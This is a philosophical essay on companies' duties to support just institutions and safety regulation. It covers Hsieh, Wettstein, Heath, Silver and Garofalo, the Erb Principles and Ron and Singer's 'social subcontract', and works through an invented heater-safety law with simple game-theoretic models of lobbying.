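Nien-hê Hsieh, a business ethicist at Harvard, considered larger gaps in the law, such as those in countries without reliable courts or regulators where multinationals may operate. In *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations* (2004), he argued that such companies sometimes have a limited duty to assist people in developing economies, a duty philosophers normally assign to the governments of rich countries. In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009), he started from the less controversial duty not to cause harm and concluded that multinationals must promote "well-ordered" social and political institutions in host countries that lack them. In Rawls's sense, a society can be well ordered without being a liberal democracy if it respects human rights and gives its members a real part in political decisions.

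Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, or at least their managers, have a duty not to cause harm.
2. Ordinary business can injure people, and courts, regulators and accountable governments keep those injuries in check.
3. In a country without such institutions, a company's operations are likely to cause harm that nobody prevents or repairs.
4. A company that operates there can avoid causing this harm only by helping to establish the missing institutions.
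5. It must therefore help to establish them.

Wettstein (2010), in *For Better or For Worse*, accepted the conclusion but denied that a duty not to harm was enough to support it. He drew on Stephen Kobrin's notion of "private political authority", the idea that some companies now have power of a kind we associate with governments. His argument can be set out in the same way:

1. Some multinationals hold political authority.
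2. Whoever holds political authority has political responsibilities.
3. Those responsibilities include positive duties as well as a duty not to harm.
4. Promoting just institutions is one of these positive duties.
5. These multinationals must therefore promote just institutions.

The two differ over the fourth step of Hsieh's argument, that avoiding harm requires a company to build institutions. A heater company selling in a country with no fire regulator seems to have easier options. It could fit the switch in every heater it sells there, or it could leave. Either way, it would stop causing fires, but the country would still have no regulator. Anyone who thinks the company must still help create one has to appeal to a positive duty, as Wettstein did.

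Hsieh's premise is more plausible when a company cannot prevent harm by being careful. For example, a mining company might pay royalties to a government that uses them to arm its police against critics. Safer machinery would not prevent this, and closing the mine might leave its workers destitute. To stay without contributing to harm, the company may then have to press for independent courts or public accounts. So the duty not to harm can lead to a duty to promote institutions, but only if the company has good reason not to change its own conduct and not to leave. This leaves open whether pressure from competitors counts as a good reason.

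Hsieh's later restatement, *The Responsibilities and Role of Business in Relation to Society* (2017), explained what kinds of harm he meant. He rejected Heath's view that markets need a morality of their own. He thought a firm that loses customers to a better product is worse off but has not been wronged, much as someone is not wronged when the person they hoped to marry chooses someone else. Damaging a competitor's factory, however, does wrong the competitor. He also acknowledged that his theory still needed an account of permissible risk. Without one, the third step is incomplete, because almost every activity carries some risk of harm. If any risk were enough, a bakery would have to campaign for better courts because one of its vans might hit someone.

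Wettstein's argument avoids that problem but covers fewer companies. An oil company that runs the roads, clinics and security guards in a remote province may well hold political authority, but a heater manufacturer with nine competitors almost certainly does not. His second step is also open to challenge, because a company might have a duty to surrender authority that no voter gave it. Critics later raised a similar democratic objection to political corporate social responsibility, the theory that companies should take on some tasks of government.

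The dispute over positive duties continues in *Beyond a Corporate Responsibility to Respect?* (Bilchitz 2026), which argues that companies have positive obligations to fulfil fundamental rights. Defenders of purely negative duties appeal to autonomy, and Bilchitz replies that autonomy has preconditions, including access to resources.

### The charge of interference

In 2009, Hsieh addressed the objection that a foreign company is meddling when it promotes political institutions. The standard he took from Rawls partly answers this objection because it leaves a country free to choose among many political systems. A company that argues for honest courts is therefore not necessarily imposing its home country's politics. The appeal to harm also helps answer the objection. A company whose operations already injure people is involved in the country's affairs, so staying silent about the courts those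 people need would not make it neutral.

In 2017, Hsieh warned that companies could undermine the state's legitimacy if they took responsibility for enforcing other parties' human rights obligations, partly because no formal mechanism holds companies accountable for using that kind of power. But he thought they should do more to help establish and support institutions that protect rights. On this view, a company may argue for a labour inspectorate but may not police other firms itself.

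That answer is convincing for open advocacy but less so for economic pressure. If a company provides half of a poor country's export earnings and threatens to leave unless parliament reforms the courts, it may override the country's choice, even if the reform is good.

### From weak states to one missing rule

Hsieh's 2009 conclusion covers countries that lack well-ordered institutions, so it does not cover a working democracy that has never required the heater switch. Fire victims there can sue, newspapers can investigate, and an agency can propose a rule. Because others can bring about the rule, the company's help is less necessary. But courts cannot compensate the dead, and survivors may be unable to prove which heater started a fire. The missing rule then leaves a gap like the one Hsieh described, though only in one market.

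Legislators sometimes leave a rule out on purpose. If they considered the switch and judged it too expensive, a company that still wants the rule is taking one side in a dispute they have settled for now. It may ask them to reconsider, and this is hard to call interference, because a functioning legislature decides and voters can remove its members. A company in a democracy is therefore freer to promote a rule than a multinational in a weak state, but it usually has less of a duty to do so.

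Hsieh discussed a case from a democracy in which the company acted after the public decision. In 2012, General Electric committed $18 million through its philanthropic arm to help train American teachers in the Common Core, a controversial set of school standards that 46 states had adopted. Hsieh asked, but did not try to answer, whether companies should stay out of some subjects until legislatures have decided, and whether large contributions and lobbyists' access are consistent with citizens' equal participation.

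Other Rawlsian arguments apply more directly to democracies, but mostly concern how a company runs itself. In *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State*, Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013) argue that the decline of the welfare state in Western countries is a reason to apply Rawls's principles to more corporate institutions. In his account of "justice failures", which Smith discusses, Abraham Singer thinks that if a state does not properly enforce its laws against discrimination, companies may have to consider fair opportunity in their own employment practices. A company could fulfil this duty on its own, without ever asking for better enforcement.

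Hsieh suggested a more direct connection: background institutions make business possible, so managers must consider what they owe to the upkeep of those institutions. He compared this with Wayne Norman's duty "to engage constructively" with regulators and others in dealing with a harm. As a minimum, he added Norman's duty not to engage destructively with reasonable attempts at regulation. These two duties are very close to the duties of support and non-opposition. A company that depends on courts and public trust owes something in return, but it could say that obeying the law and paying its taxes is enough. Its dependence does not show that it must also testify for the heater bill.

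### How much, and for which causes

Under Rawls's limit on cost, a duty to promote just laws cannot require a company's entire budget, but the limit does not specify how much spending is too much. Hsieh also thought that ordinary morality demands less positive action than restraint. A duty mild enough for everyone to accept may require little more than testimony. A duty to run a costly campaign needs a further justification, such as harm that the company is already causing.

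The answer also depends on which costs count. In the invented figures above, the switch law reduced one manufacturer's profit by $1 million a year. If such losses count as a cost of supporting the law, a company can claim that support is too expensive whenever a law would hurt it, which is when a duty would matter most. Bowie's point about undeserved advantages is a good reason to exclude these losses and count only the cost of the support itself.

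Suppose the company can supply its fire records and send an engineer to testify for $50,000, and this raises the chance of the law passing by one percentage point. The law's net benefit is $6 million a year, so this help is worth $60,000 on average for each year the law would be in force and pays for itself within a year. A $5 million advertising campaign that raised the chance by five points would be worth $300,000 a year and would take nearly 17 years to pay for itself.

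The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that when some people refuse to help with a common task, the others don't have to do more than their fair share. If ten manufacturers should split the cost of a $200,000 study of heater fires equally and nine refuse, the tenth still owes only $20,000. That is too little to pay for the study, but the company could use the money to publish its own records.

Whether a company may choose its causes depends on why it has the duty. A general duty to further justice seems to leave a choice, just as a duty to give to charity lets the giver choose the charity. The heater company could then ignore fires and sponsor a campaign for prison reform, which looks like an evasion. A duty based on harm does not allow this, because the company must deal with the harm it helps to cause. Smith starts from the idea that the state delegates to private firms many decisions about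 how to provide important goods, and he suggests limiting a firm's wider responsibilities to the goods it provides. A drug company would then be responsible for aspects of public health, and a social media company for how it handles information. On either account, the heater company must support heater safety. It may also support prison reform if its shareholders agree, but that would not make up for refusing to tell a committee how often its heaters catch fire.

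## Competition as an excuse, and what a firm that pleads it owes

A company criticized for the harm it does can answer that its competitors leave it no choice. Baumol's manager gave this answer about his river. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, said something similar in 2015 to an Irish parliamentary inquiry into the banking crisis. As Silver and Garofalo recount, critics had faulted the bank for lending too much to property developers before the 2008 crash. Gleeson replied that if it had stopped, its competitors would have met its customers "with glee" within a week. Philosophers disagree about how far this answer excuses a company, and Heath attached a condition to it that comes close to a duty to support regulation.

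### Justification and excuse

Someone accused of doing wrong can offer a justification or an excuse. A person with a justification did nothing wrong, like a neighbour who breaks down a door to rescue a child from a fire. A person with an excuse acted wrongly, but others should not blame her. In an example from Silver and Garofalo, Jill puts poison in Mary's tea because it came in a bag labelled "sugar". The difference matters here because a practice that is merely excused still ought to end, and a law may be the way to end it.

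Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, asked in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991) when widespread bad conduct justifies joining in. He proposed five conditions. Two concern serious harm that refusing would unavoidably cause, to the person who refuses or to someone else. Two others concern influence, such as whether joining in would encourage other people to behave badly. Green also weighed the direct harm that joining in does to others. For Green, harm counts as unavoidable only after a reasonable and impartial comparison of the alternatives. A firm that could avoid the bad conduct only by going out of business would qualify.

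The condition about harm to other people covers the familiar defence that someone worse would do the job instead. Green associated this defence with the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that their cooperation prevented even greater suffering. He thought the reasoning was valid but that its factual premise usually turned out to be tragically mistaken. A company that says a less careful rival would take its customers is also relying on a prediction, and should have to give evidence for it.

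Richard De George replied in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people do not usually accept this plea as a justification. He points out that children try it on their parents without success, and that when Abraham pleaded for Sodom, he asked God to spare the city if ten just men lived there and did not claim that anyone was just for doing what everybody did. Green answered him in *Everyone's Doing It* (1991). De George's examples count against the slogan more than against Green's conditions, which depend on what happens to the one person who refuses to take part, not just on how many others do.

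In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka excused a firm for breaking a moral rule defensively, to avoid losing out to rivals who were already breaking it, but not offensively, to gain an advantage over rivals who complied. Heath criticised this distinction in his 2018 article, "But Everyone Else Is Doing It". One of his cases was the American pulp and paper companies that burned extra fossil fuel around 2009 to exploit a loophole, partly to avoid bankruptcy. Outsiders cannot easily tell defence from offence, because the difference depends on managers' intentions. Heath observed that each firm tends to see its own conduct as defensive and everyone else's as offensive, so that all of them feel "morally entitled to defect".

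Heath thought that competition could excuse such conduct but not justify it. According to Silver and Garofalo, he held that a company has this excuse only if it has lobbied for a system that would have prevented the wrong. He also thought that firms in industries that regularly exploit market failures must lobby for better regulation. This duty goes further than the rule against opposing regulation in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*.

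### Whether a company's survival can excuse it

Silver and Garofalo base the excuse on the work of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described life without government as a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes thought that people living without government must still want moral rules to prevail, but need not follow them when doing so would make them "prey to others". Silver and Garofalo draw two conditions for the excuse from this. The agent must have no assurance that others will follow the rules that protect it, and breaking a rule must be necessary to protect its vital interests. A firm can meet the first condition even in a well-governed country, because the state deliberately lets companies ruin each other through competition.

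The excuse does not extend to most of the people who work for the firm. A manager whose employer fails can usually find another job or draw unemployment benefits, so her vital interests are fairly safe. The firm itself can claim the excuse only if it is a moral agent whose survival matters for its own sake. Most philosophers who think companies can be responsible for their actions do not think a company's survival matters in this way. And if a company's duties are really those of its managers, as Hasnas's view implies, nobody is left to claim the excuse. Silver and Garofalo also exclude small firms, because such firms are not complex enough to be agents separate from their owners. Oddly, a large manufacturer might then have the excuse while a family workshop close to bankruptcy would not.

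Silver and Garofalo add that the public may have no standing to blame companies, because most people would probably do the same in a company's position and society designed the market that puts it there. This seems too generous to companies, because a family whose flat burned down did not design the heater market and can object to the missing switch without hypocrisy.

Silver and Garofalo argue that even if a firm's survival matters morally, competition excuses only conduct that is necessary to avoid a net competitive disadvantage. The firm must show that a reasonable management team could not have identified a less harmful strategy that would have worked. A monopoly cannot meet this test, nor can a firm that has captured its regulator. Gleeson testified that refusing to lend would have damaged the bank, "but not as much as the crash did", so in hindsight the lending was not necessary for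 the bank's survival. He added that the bank had lacked the insight to see this at the time, but that is a claim of ignorance, not of competitive pressure.

A firm that behaves badly first is harder to excuse, but Silver and Garofalo would sometimes excuse it if going second would put it at a serious disadvantage and it had no better option. They argue that this test is less subjective than Kavka's, because management scholars have studied when moving first gives a firm an advantage. Heath's worry still applies, because if several firms each reasonably expect the others to start cutting corners, all of them could have an excuse before any of them has done so.

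### When rivals break the law

Once a heater law is in force, a careful firm's cheaper rivals may be breaking it. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes argues that this usually does not justify the careful firm in breaking the law too, even if it will fail otherwise. He imagines producers of identical widgets who compete only on price. One starts evading a tax larger than the others' whole profit margin and cuts its price, so the others must match the cut or lose their customers. Hughes agrees that this is unfair to them. He also thinks it is hard to explain why they should put up with it if the duty to obey the law is based on fairness, since their rival is not doing its part.

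Hughes's own answer draws on Kant. Every business needs other people to respect its property, and the law creates most property rights. If a firm evades tax to avoid being the victim of other firms' evasion, it has no standing to complain when its customers shoplift to avoid being the victims of its own. A firm must therefore obey laws that settle who may use which resources, including tax law, overtime rules and limits on air pollution. Hughes extends the argument to safety regulations, because everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from others. A heater company would have to fit the switch once the law required it, whatever its rivals did.

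Hughes allows some exceptions. Workers who would otherwise starve may take untaxed jobs. A custom can also replace a law, as in Italy in the 1970s, where tax authorities expected firms to understate their profits by 30 to 70% and then negotiated the bill. Competition can probably justify breaking some minor rules. If one removal company saves money by ignoring one-hour parking limits, its rivals may do the same to protect their position, since their business does not depend on perfectly efficient parking.

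So a company has much less room to plead competition after a safety law passes than before. Hughes's case also suggests that support for a law should include support for enforcing it. In the two-firm model above, a penalty of 2 worked only if inspectors caught slightly more than half of all violations. Hughes mentions lobbying for stricter enforcement as one option for firms that obey the law. A heater company that endorsed the switch law and then lobbied to cut the inspectors' budget would help bring back the competitive pressure it had complained of.

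### From the excuse to support

Heath's condition looks at first like an arbitrary price for an excuse. Premises from several other writers help to explain it. None of them sets out the whole argument below, and the way the steps fit together is a reconstruction:

1. *A company admits that its conduct is wrong, but says it would do better if its rivals did too.* Baumol's manager took this position.
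2. *The plea holds only while the cost of doing better is unavoidable.* This comes from Green's comparison of alternatives and from Silver and Garofalo's requirement of necessity.
3. *A common rule would remove that cost.* Baumol thought so. Williams (2018), in *Regulation Enables*, similarly argues that well-designed and properly enforced regulation lets companies operate in ways that society can accept.
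4. *The company can help to obtain the rule at reasonable cost.* Silver and Garofalo think that lobbying for reform is unlikely to be expensive enough to put a firm at a competitive disadvantage.
5. *The company must therefore help to obtain the rule, or lose the plea.* This is Heath's conclusion.

Under this argument, the company can fit the switch without waiting for a law, help to get the law passed, or accept blame for the fires. A company that has done nothing wrong owes none of these. For example, if the switch cost more than all the damage it prevented, selling heaters without it would need no excuse. But the argument still holds if competition is treated as a justification rather than an excuse, because Green's justification also requires the harm to be unavoidable.

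Step 3 needs a qualification, because a common rule removes the disadvantage of acting alone but not the expense of the switch. In an earlier example, the switch law cost one manufacturer $1 million a year even though it applied to everyone. The manufacturer cannot use this loss to escape the argument, because it said that its rivals were the obstacle. If it still objects when they all have to fit the switch, they were not the real reason. Step 3 partly fails when the law cannot bind every rival, as with AI developers in different countries, discussed below.

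The manufacturers might instead agree among themselves to fit the switch, but competition law can prevent this. *Doing Good Together* (2018), an article on whether the law should allow companies to cooperate for social ends, notes that a purely economic reading of competition law would require authorities to prohibit such agreements. That possibility makes a public rule more important and weakens the excuse of a company that praises voluntary cooperation while knowing it would be illegal.

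Step 4 is usually true, although some kinds of support are riskier than others. If one manufacturer publishes its fire records, it may face lawsuits and lose customers to rivals whose heaters are just as dangerous. It could avoid most of that risk by asking the regulator to demand the same records from every manufacturer.

The most serious difficulty is the move to step 5, because supporting a bill today does not make today's costs avoidable. If the bill takes three years to pass, a company that is alone in fitting the switch will lose customers for those years whether or not it testifies. It is not obvious why staying silent should deprive it of an excuse based on this loss.

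One reply is that a company that could have asked for a rule ten years ago may be partly responsible for the competitive pressure it faces now. A driver whose brakes fail cannot stop in time, but people still blame him if he knew about the fault and put off the repair. This argument works only if asking would probably have made a difference, and a single company's testimony seldom decides whether a bill passes.

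A better reply draws on the view of excuses that Silver and Garofalo adopt. On this view, people normally infer from a wrongful act that the person did not care enough about the victim, and an excuse blocks that inference. Jill's mistake about the sugar shows that she meant Mary no harm. A company that blames competition for its dangerous heaters likewise claims to care about the fires. Passing up an easy chance to help prevent them undermines that claim, much as indifference to the law would. Hobbes's requirement that people always want moral rules to prevail supports the same conclusion. This reply does not depend on whether the bill passes, so it applies even to a company with little influence.

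It also shows why a token effort would not be enough. One letter to a legislator would hardly justify selling unsafe heaters for 20 years, because it would be weak evidence of concern. The effort has to bear some relation to the harm and last as long as the harm does. Silver and Garofalo's account puts a rather high limit on the effort a company owes, since competition would excuse the company only from support expensive enough to leave it at a net disadvantage.

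### Silence compared with opposition

A company that campaigns against a justified rule loses the excuse on either reply. It is working to preserve the competitive pressure it cites in its defence, and its campaign shows that it prefers the present arrangement. If Allied Irish Banks had fought a limit on property lending by all banks, for instance, Gleeson could not have blamed the bank's competitors for what followed. A company can oppose a badly drafted bill and keep the excuse, provided it proposes a workable rule and would accept being bound by it.

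Silence is weaker evidence because it has more possible explanations. A small manufacturer keeps its excuse if it has no lobbyist or useful data and reasonably believes that its trade association has already made the case for the bill. The largest manufacturer in the industry cannot say that politics is too expensive or outside its business if its lobbyists visit the same committee every month to discuss taxes and tariffs. A company that refuses a committee's request for the only reliable fire records has almost no excuse left.

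Companies may also stay silent because they have doubts about the bill. Honest doubts are a good reason not to endorse a bill, but they don't justify hiding those doubts from legislators. A company can say that it wants a rule binding every manufacturer and explain what is wrong with this one. That would require very little of the company, preserve its excuse, and give legislators a chance to correct the bill.

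### Why firms that want a rule may not ask for it

Silver and Garofalo suggest that firms probably have an interest in lobbying for such reforms anyway. But each firm may prefer to leave the lobbying to others.

In the two-firm model, a rule that made both firms safe would be worth 2 to each. Suppose each firm's support raises the chance of the rule by 0.1 and subtracts 0.25 from that firm's payoff. A firm that acts alone gains 0.2 on average and loses 0.25, for a net loss of 0.05. If both act, the chance rises by 0.2, so each gains 0.4 on average and loses 0.25, for a net gain of 0.15. The table shows all four results for one firm, relative to neither firm acting.

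| | Rival supports the rule | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supports the rule | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Firm stays silent | 0.20 | 0 |

Deciding whether to ask for the rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the firms wanted the rule to solve. Each firm does better by 0.05 if it stays silent, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent and gain nothing, although each would gain 0.15 if both spoke.

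The second dilemma is milder than the first and more sensitive to the figures. If a firm's gain from the rule were 3 instead of 2, its own support would be worth 0.3, more than the cost of 0.25. Rules also tend to last, and if the gain of 2 came every year for ten years, acting alone would be worth 2 for the same cost. A firm would then stay silent out of self-interest only if it had much less influence. If its support raised the chance of the rule by just 0.01, for example, its benefit would fall back to 0.2. So when a large, influential company says nothing about a rule that it claims to want, free riding is not always a convincing explanation, and the company may not expect to gain from the rule at all.

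The number of firms also matters. In the next table, the rule is still worth 4 to the whole industry, but the industry has either two or five equal firms.

| Number of firms | Gain to each from the rule | Result of acting alone | Result if all act | Result of silence while all others act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

With five firms, each still gains 0.15 if they all act together. But each receives a smaller share of the benefit its own support produces, so it loses more by acting alone and gains more by staying silent when the others act. The result also changes if the firms are unequal. If one of two firms would receive 3 of the total gain of 4, its own support would be worth 0.3 to it, and it would act even if its rival did nothing.

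A small number of firms can also watch each other. Suppose two firms expect a series of similar bills, and each will stop supporting them for good if the other ever stays silent. A firm that free rides gains an extra 0.05 once and then loses 0.15 in every later campaign, so support is worthwhile if each campaign has at least a 25% chance of leading to another. With five firms, free riding gains an extra 0.17 the first time, and the chance of another campaign has to be at least 53%. A firm's failure to testify is also easier to notice among two firms than among fifty.

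Trade associations can solve part of the problem by collecting dues from all their members and lobbying on their behalf. Buchanan (2025), in *Business Collective Action*, reviews research on such joint efforts by competing firms. But an association whose members disagree about the rule may do nothing or side with the members who would lose most. A simpler remedy for two firms that both want the rule is to write a joint letter and agree to send it only if both sign. Neither can then benefit from the other's signature while withholding its own, so each signs to gain 0.15 rather than nothing.

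If no such arrangement is possible, a company might plead competition again, saying it would support the rule if its rivals shared the cost. This excuse is much weaker than the first. In the model, a firm that turns safe alone loses its entire profit of 1, while a firm that supports the rule alone loses 0.05 on average, and only the 0.25 it spent if its effort fails. Losses that small don't threaten the firm's survival, which was the basis of the first excuse.

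A company also remains responsible for a problem that many others share. Schwenkenbecher, in *Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change*, describes climate change as a collective action problem that governments, organisations and individuals can address only by acting together, but she still holds that firms have obligations to mitigate it. So many people and organisations contribute to climate change that a company can say with some plausibility that its own part makes little difference. Heater manufacturers can say this less plausibly, because there are only ten of them in the earlier examples, few enough for a committee considering the switch law to hear from them all.

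## Corporate political responsibility and the democratic objection, 2018 to 2025

A committee can ask ten heater manufacturers where they stand on the switch law, but customers and investors usually cannot find out. Agencies that rate companies for social responsibility have mostly looked at what a company makes and emits rather than what it asks of legislators. In 2018, thirteen scholars proposed also judging companies by the laws they support or oppose. Other writers think companies already have too much political power and should use less of it, even when the law they want is good.

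### Judging companies by their politics

*CSR Needs CPR* (Lyon, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) argued that a company's lobbying and campaign money may affect the environment more than its efforts to clean up its own operations. CSR is corporate social responsibility, and CPR is corporate political responsibility, which the paper defined as disclosing political activities and advocating "socially and environmentally beneficial public policies". Ratings at the time almost entirely missed political responsibility. A well-known system from the index provider MSCI covered 37 issues, from packaging waste to executive pay, and none explicitly concerned political action.

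The omission can badly distort a rating. If one of the ten heater manufacturers fits the switch but successfully lobbies against the law, the other nine firms' heaters keep causing fires. That manufacturer would still get full marks on a rating based on its own heaters.

Lyon and colleagues asked companies to disclose their political activity, bring it into line with their public statements, and support policies that would let them act more responsibly without falling behind competitors. The third request is close to Baumol's advice to the polluting manager, except that Lyon and colleagues thought it "unrealistic" to expect a firm to support a policy that would cost it much money. They would not ask an oil company to support restrictions on fracking, but they might ask it to support limits on greenhouse gas emissions from fracking, because those limits would add little to its costs.

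The heater company that stands to lose $1 million a year might therefore have no duty to support the switch law or to refrain from opposing it. But the exception is based on a prediction about what companies will do, which does not determine what they ought to do, and a rating agency can lower a company's score even for conduct that everyone expected.

The proposal also requires somebody to decide which policies are beneficial. Lyon and colleagues acknowledged that reasonable people disagree about this, and left campaigners and investors to debate individual cases. Subsidies for rooftop solar panels, for instance, may cut emissions but make the electricity grid harder to manage. In *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility*, Lyon later gave a more definite standard, which includes publicly advocating an end to market failures and special-interest subsidies. This standard creates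 a duty to support roughly the same laws that Heath's rule forbids companies to oppose.

### The Erb Principles

From 2021, the University of Michigan's Erb Institute convened a group of business leaders to write a code of political conduct. *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (Lyon and Doty, 2023) presents the resulting code, which groups companies' responsibilities under four headings.

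| Principle | What companies must do | Whether it requires support for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Obey the law, put no pressure on employees or shareholders, and explain why the company has reason to engage with an issue | No |
| Accountability | Strive to align political activity, including that of trade associations, with the company's values and commitments, and correct any mismatch | Only if the company's own commitments imply it |
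| Responsibility | Champion market rules that reduce externalities, support constitutional democracy, argue in good faith from evidence, and strive not to contribute to harm | Yes, in general terms |
| Transparency | Publish political spending, positions and affiliations, and give elected representatives the accurate information they need | It requires evidence but not endorsement |

The word "champion" seems to create a duty of support, and Lyon and Doty list championing among the foundational responsibilities, not the optional ones. But they also explain that the last three principles cover how a company should engage once it has decided it has an authentic reason to. A heater company has such a reason because its products cause the fires. The text does not clearly require the company to act on that reason. The Fulcrum's *How a framework for corporate political responsibility can enhance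 business* describes the code as a thought process that does not prescribe specific policy positions.

The taskforce chose even less demanding actions for its first year. A company could show its commitment by adopting a code of conduct on political spending or a reporting standard on public policy, or by publicly promising not to spend company funds on elections. It could do all three without supporting any law. In practice, the Principles mostly call for transparency and consistency, with a broad duty of support that each company can interpret for itself.

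IBM and Danone North America were among the first companies to back the Erb Principles, according to *Corporate Political Activity Decision-Making Framework* (Morrison, 2023). The Good Lobby's *TGL Scorecard Erb Principles* (2024) ranked the Principles third among 27 standards for corporate political conduct, though they earned only 116 of 200 points.

### When a trade association lobbies the other way

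Lyon and colleagues gave an example of the inconsistency such codes are meant to prevent. The chief executives of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter in the Wall Street Journal urging the United States to stay in the Paris Agreement. At the same time, their companies supported the Industrial Energy Consumers of America, a lobbying group that was pressing the government to leave it.

The letter may have been sincere. Large manufacturers have many reasons to join a group that lobbies on energy, and one member may have little control over the group's position on a treaty. But unless the companies also told readers about the group, the public saw the position in the letter and not the conflicting lobbying the companies helped fund. Under the Erb Principles, each company would have to disclose what it paid and take "meaningful and proactive steps" to correct the mismatch.

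Suppose the heater company spends $50,000 on testimony for the switch law and pays $300,000 a year to an association that uses a third of its income to fight the law. The company is then spending $100,000 against the law, twice what it spends for it. It could ask the association to stay neutral. If that failed, it could tell the committee that the association did not speak for it on this bill, withhold the $100,000 from its dues, or leave. Telling the committee costs almost nothing and may matter most, because associations often persuade legislators by claiming that a whole industry agrees.

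Lyon and Doty (2023) argued in a separate article that associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce can be constructive if they follow the four principles themselves. This would help members with too little influence to change an association's position alone.

However, Dow and Corning could also have been consistent by not signing the letter. A heater company that promises nothing and fights every safety rule has no mismatch to correct. Lyon and colleagues warned companies that inconsistency exposes them to charges of hypocrisy, as when Target, a retailer known for supporting gay rights, donated to a group backing a candidate who opposed same-sex marriage. A company can reduce that risk by saying less in public. Alignment therefore helps hold companies to commitments they have already made, but it cannot replace a duty that concerns the law itself.

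### Two arguments for using less political power

Before Lyon and colleagues made their proposal, the business ethicist Miguel Alzola had argued in *Corporate Dystopia* (2013) that companies do wrong by using the political opportunities American law gives them. He located the wrong in the system of lobbying and campaign finance, which he found inconsistent with political equality and consent, and rejected the usual complaint that corporate political spending leads to bad policy. Companies that take advantage of the system, he argued, help to undermine democracy, both in society and within the company.

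If corporate political spending is wrong regardless of its results, spending to support a good law can be wrong too. The heater company might give $1 million to groups that elect supporters of the switch law. A tenant who fears fires and a shopper who wants a cheap heater each have one vote and no comparable sum to spend. The company would also be using its resources for a cause that shareholders and employees who dislike the law never agreed to support. This objection goes further than Friedman's complaint about executives acting as unelected civil servants, because it also covers executives who leave the decision to the legislature but pay to influence it.

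Masconale and Sepe (2022), in *Citizen Corp*, found a related problem in corporate activism on divisive social issues. Large investors increasingly choose shares partly on moral grounds, so a company can become more valuable by taking the side that most of its investors favour. They argue that this threatens the political freedom of people in the minority, especially employees. This concern is weaker for a heater switch than for abortion or gun control, since few employees would feel that a safety standard offended their convictions.

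The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks the equality argument applies too broadly. In Santa Clara University's *Interviewing Eugene Volokh*, he replied that anyone who objects to money buying influence must also object to unions, charities, wealthy individuals and media companies. One possible answer is that people who join a campaign group know that it campaigns, whereas a heater company gets its money from people who wanted a heater. This answer supports an objection based on consent better than one based on equality, because a billionaire who spends her own money needs nobody's consent but still has far more influence than her neighbours. Volokh's point therefore extends the equality objection to other powerful people and groups, but it still applies to companies.

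Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion by economic reasoning. In *Does a CEO Have a Duty to Lobby?* (ProMarket, 2016, republished 2020), he began with Gary Becker's theory that competition between lobbies leads to efficient laws. Zingales thought this would be true only if all interests could organise and pay for lobbying equally well, and if lobbying did nothing but inform legislators. People who want clean water find it much harder to organise than the companies polluting it. And when lobbyists seek influence instead of supplying facts, each side spends more to cancel out the other.

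A simple model shows how lobbying money is wasted. Suppose the switch law would cost a heater maker $8 million and earn a switch maker $8 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending. If each spends $2 million, each wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing its budget alone. If the switch maker spent $3 million instead, its chance would rise to 60%, adding $0.8 million to its expected gain for an extra $1 million. If each had spent only $200,000, the odds would have been the same and they would have saved $3.6 million in total.

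If a safety charity with $500,000 takes the switch maker's place, the heater maker does best by spending $1.5 million, and the charity wins only one time in four, even if the law is worth more than $8 million to households. A second heater maker that wants the law could even the odds by spending $1 million on the charity's side, but the first would then have reason to spend more.

Zingales rejected the claim that chief executives have an economic duty to shareholders to lobby for profit, concluding that lobbying tends to be excessive. His argument also counts against a duty to outspend the opponents of a good law, but not against giving legislators facts, since lobbying that informs them satisfies one of his two conditions. He suggested taxing lobbying progressively, giving the revenue to public interest groups, and publicly criticising companies that lobby for unjustified favours.

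### The social subcontract

Abraham Singer and Amit Ron have developed the democratic objection into a general theory of business ethics. They presented its central idea in an article, "The Social Subcontract" (Singer and Ron 2023), and then in a book, *Everyone's Business* (Ron and Singer 2024). As Berkey explains in a review of the book for *Political Science Quarterly*, the idea is that a democratic public sets up markets because competition is a good way to use resources, and firms are like subcontractors the public has hired to compete. On this view, firms have wide discretion over how to do the job, but only fair democratic procedures can make the arrangement legitimate, so firms must respect the spirit of those procedures as well as the letter.

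Like Heath's, the theory holds that companies are permitted to seek profit because doing so serves a purpose. Ron and Singer add that the public must remain free to change the terms of that permission. Companies may choose how they pursue profit, but they may not corrupt the public's oversight of them.

Rocchi, in a review of *Everyone's Business*, notes that Ron and Singer call the resulting duties "second-order obligations" because they concern the political processes that give business its position. Singer described three of them in a March 2026 lecture, according to ECGI, a corporate governance institute. Companies must respect the purpose of democratic laws, open decisions with large public consequences to scrutiny, and consider how their conduct affects democracy. Good intentions do not exempt a company from these duties, since putting its own judgement in place of a democratic procedure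 still weakens political equality.

In their chapter on lobbying, Ron and Singer argue that lobbying can help a democracy by informing public debate and helping to solve shared problems, according to Néron's (2025) review of *Everyone's Business*. It becomes a form of corruption when companies do it in secret, because citizens who are "left in the dark" cannot take part in the decision. The heater company may therefore testify openly for the switch law, but it may not secretly finance a residents' group that campaigns for it, even if the group's arguments are sound and the law would prevent fires.

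Openness alone would also let the company testify against the law. Ron and Singer's restriction on disproportionate power is more useful here. As Berkey describes it, powerful agents must not use such power to advance their interests, at least when this would frustrate democratic values or the purposes for which the public empowered them. A dominant manufacturer that used its power to defeat the switch law would protect a market failure and so frustrate the purpose of the market. Using the same power to pass the law would serve that purpose but still conflict with equality. The theory therefore gives companies a fairly firm reason not to use great power to oppose a justified law, but only cautious permission to use it in support of one.

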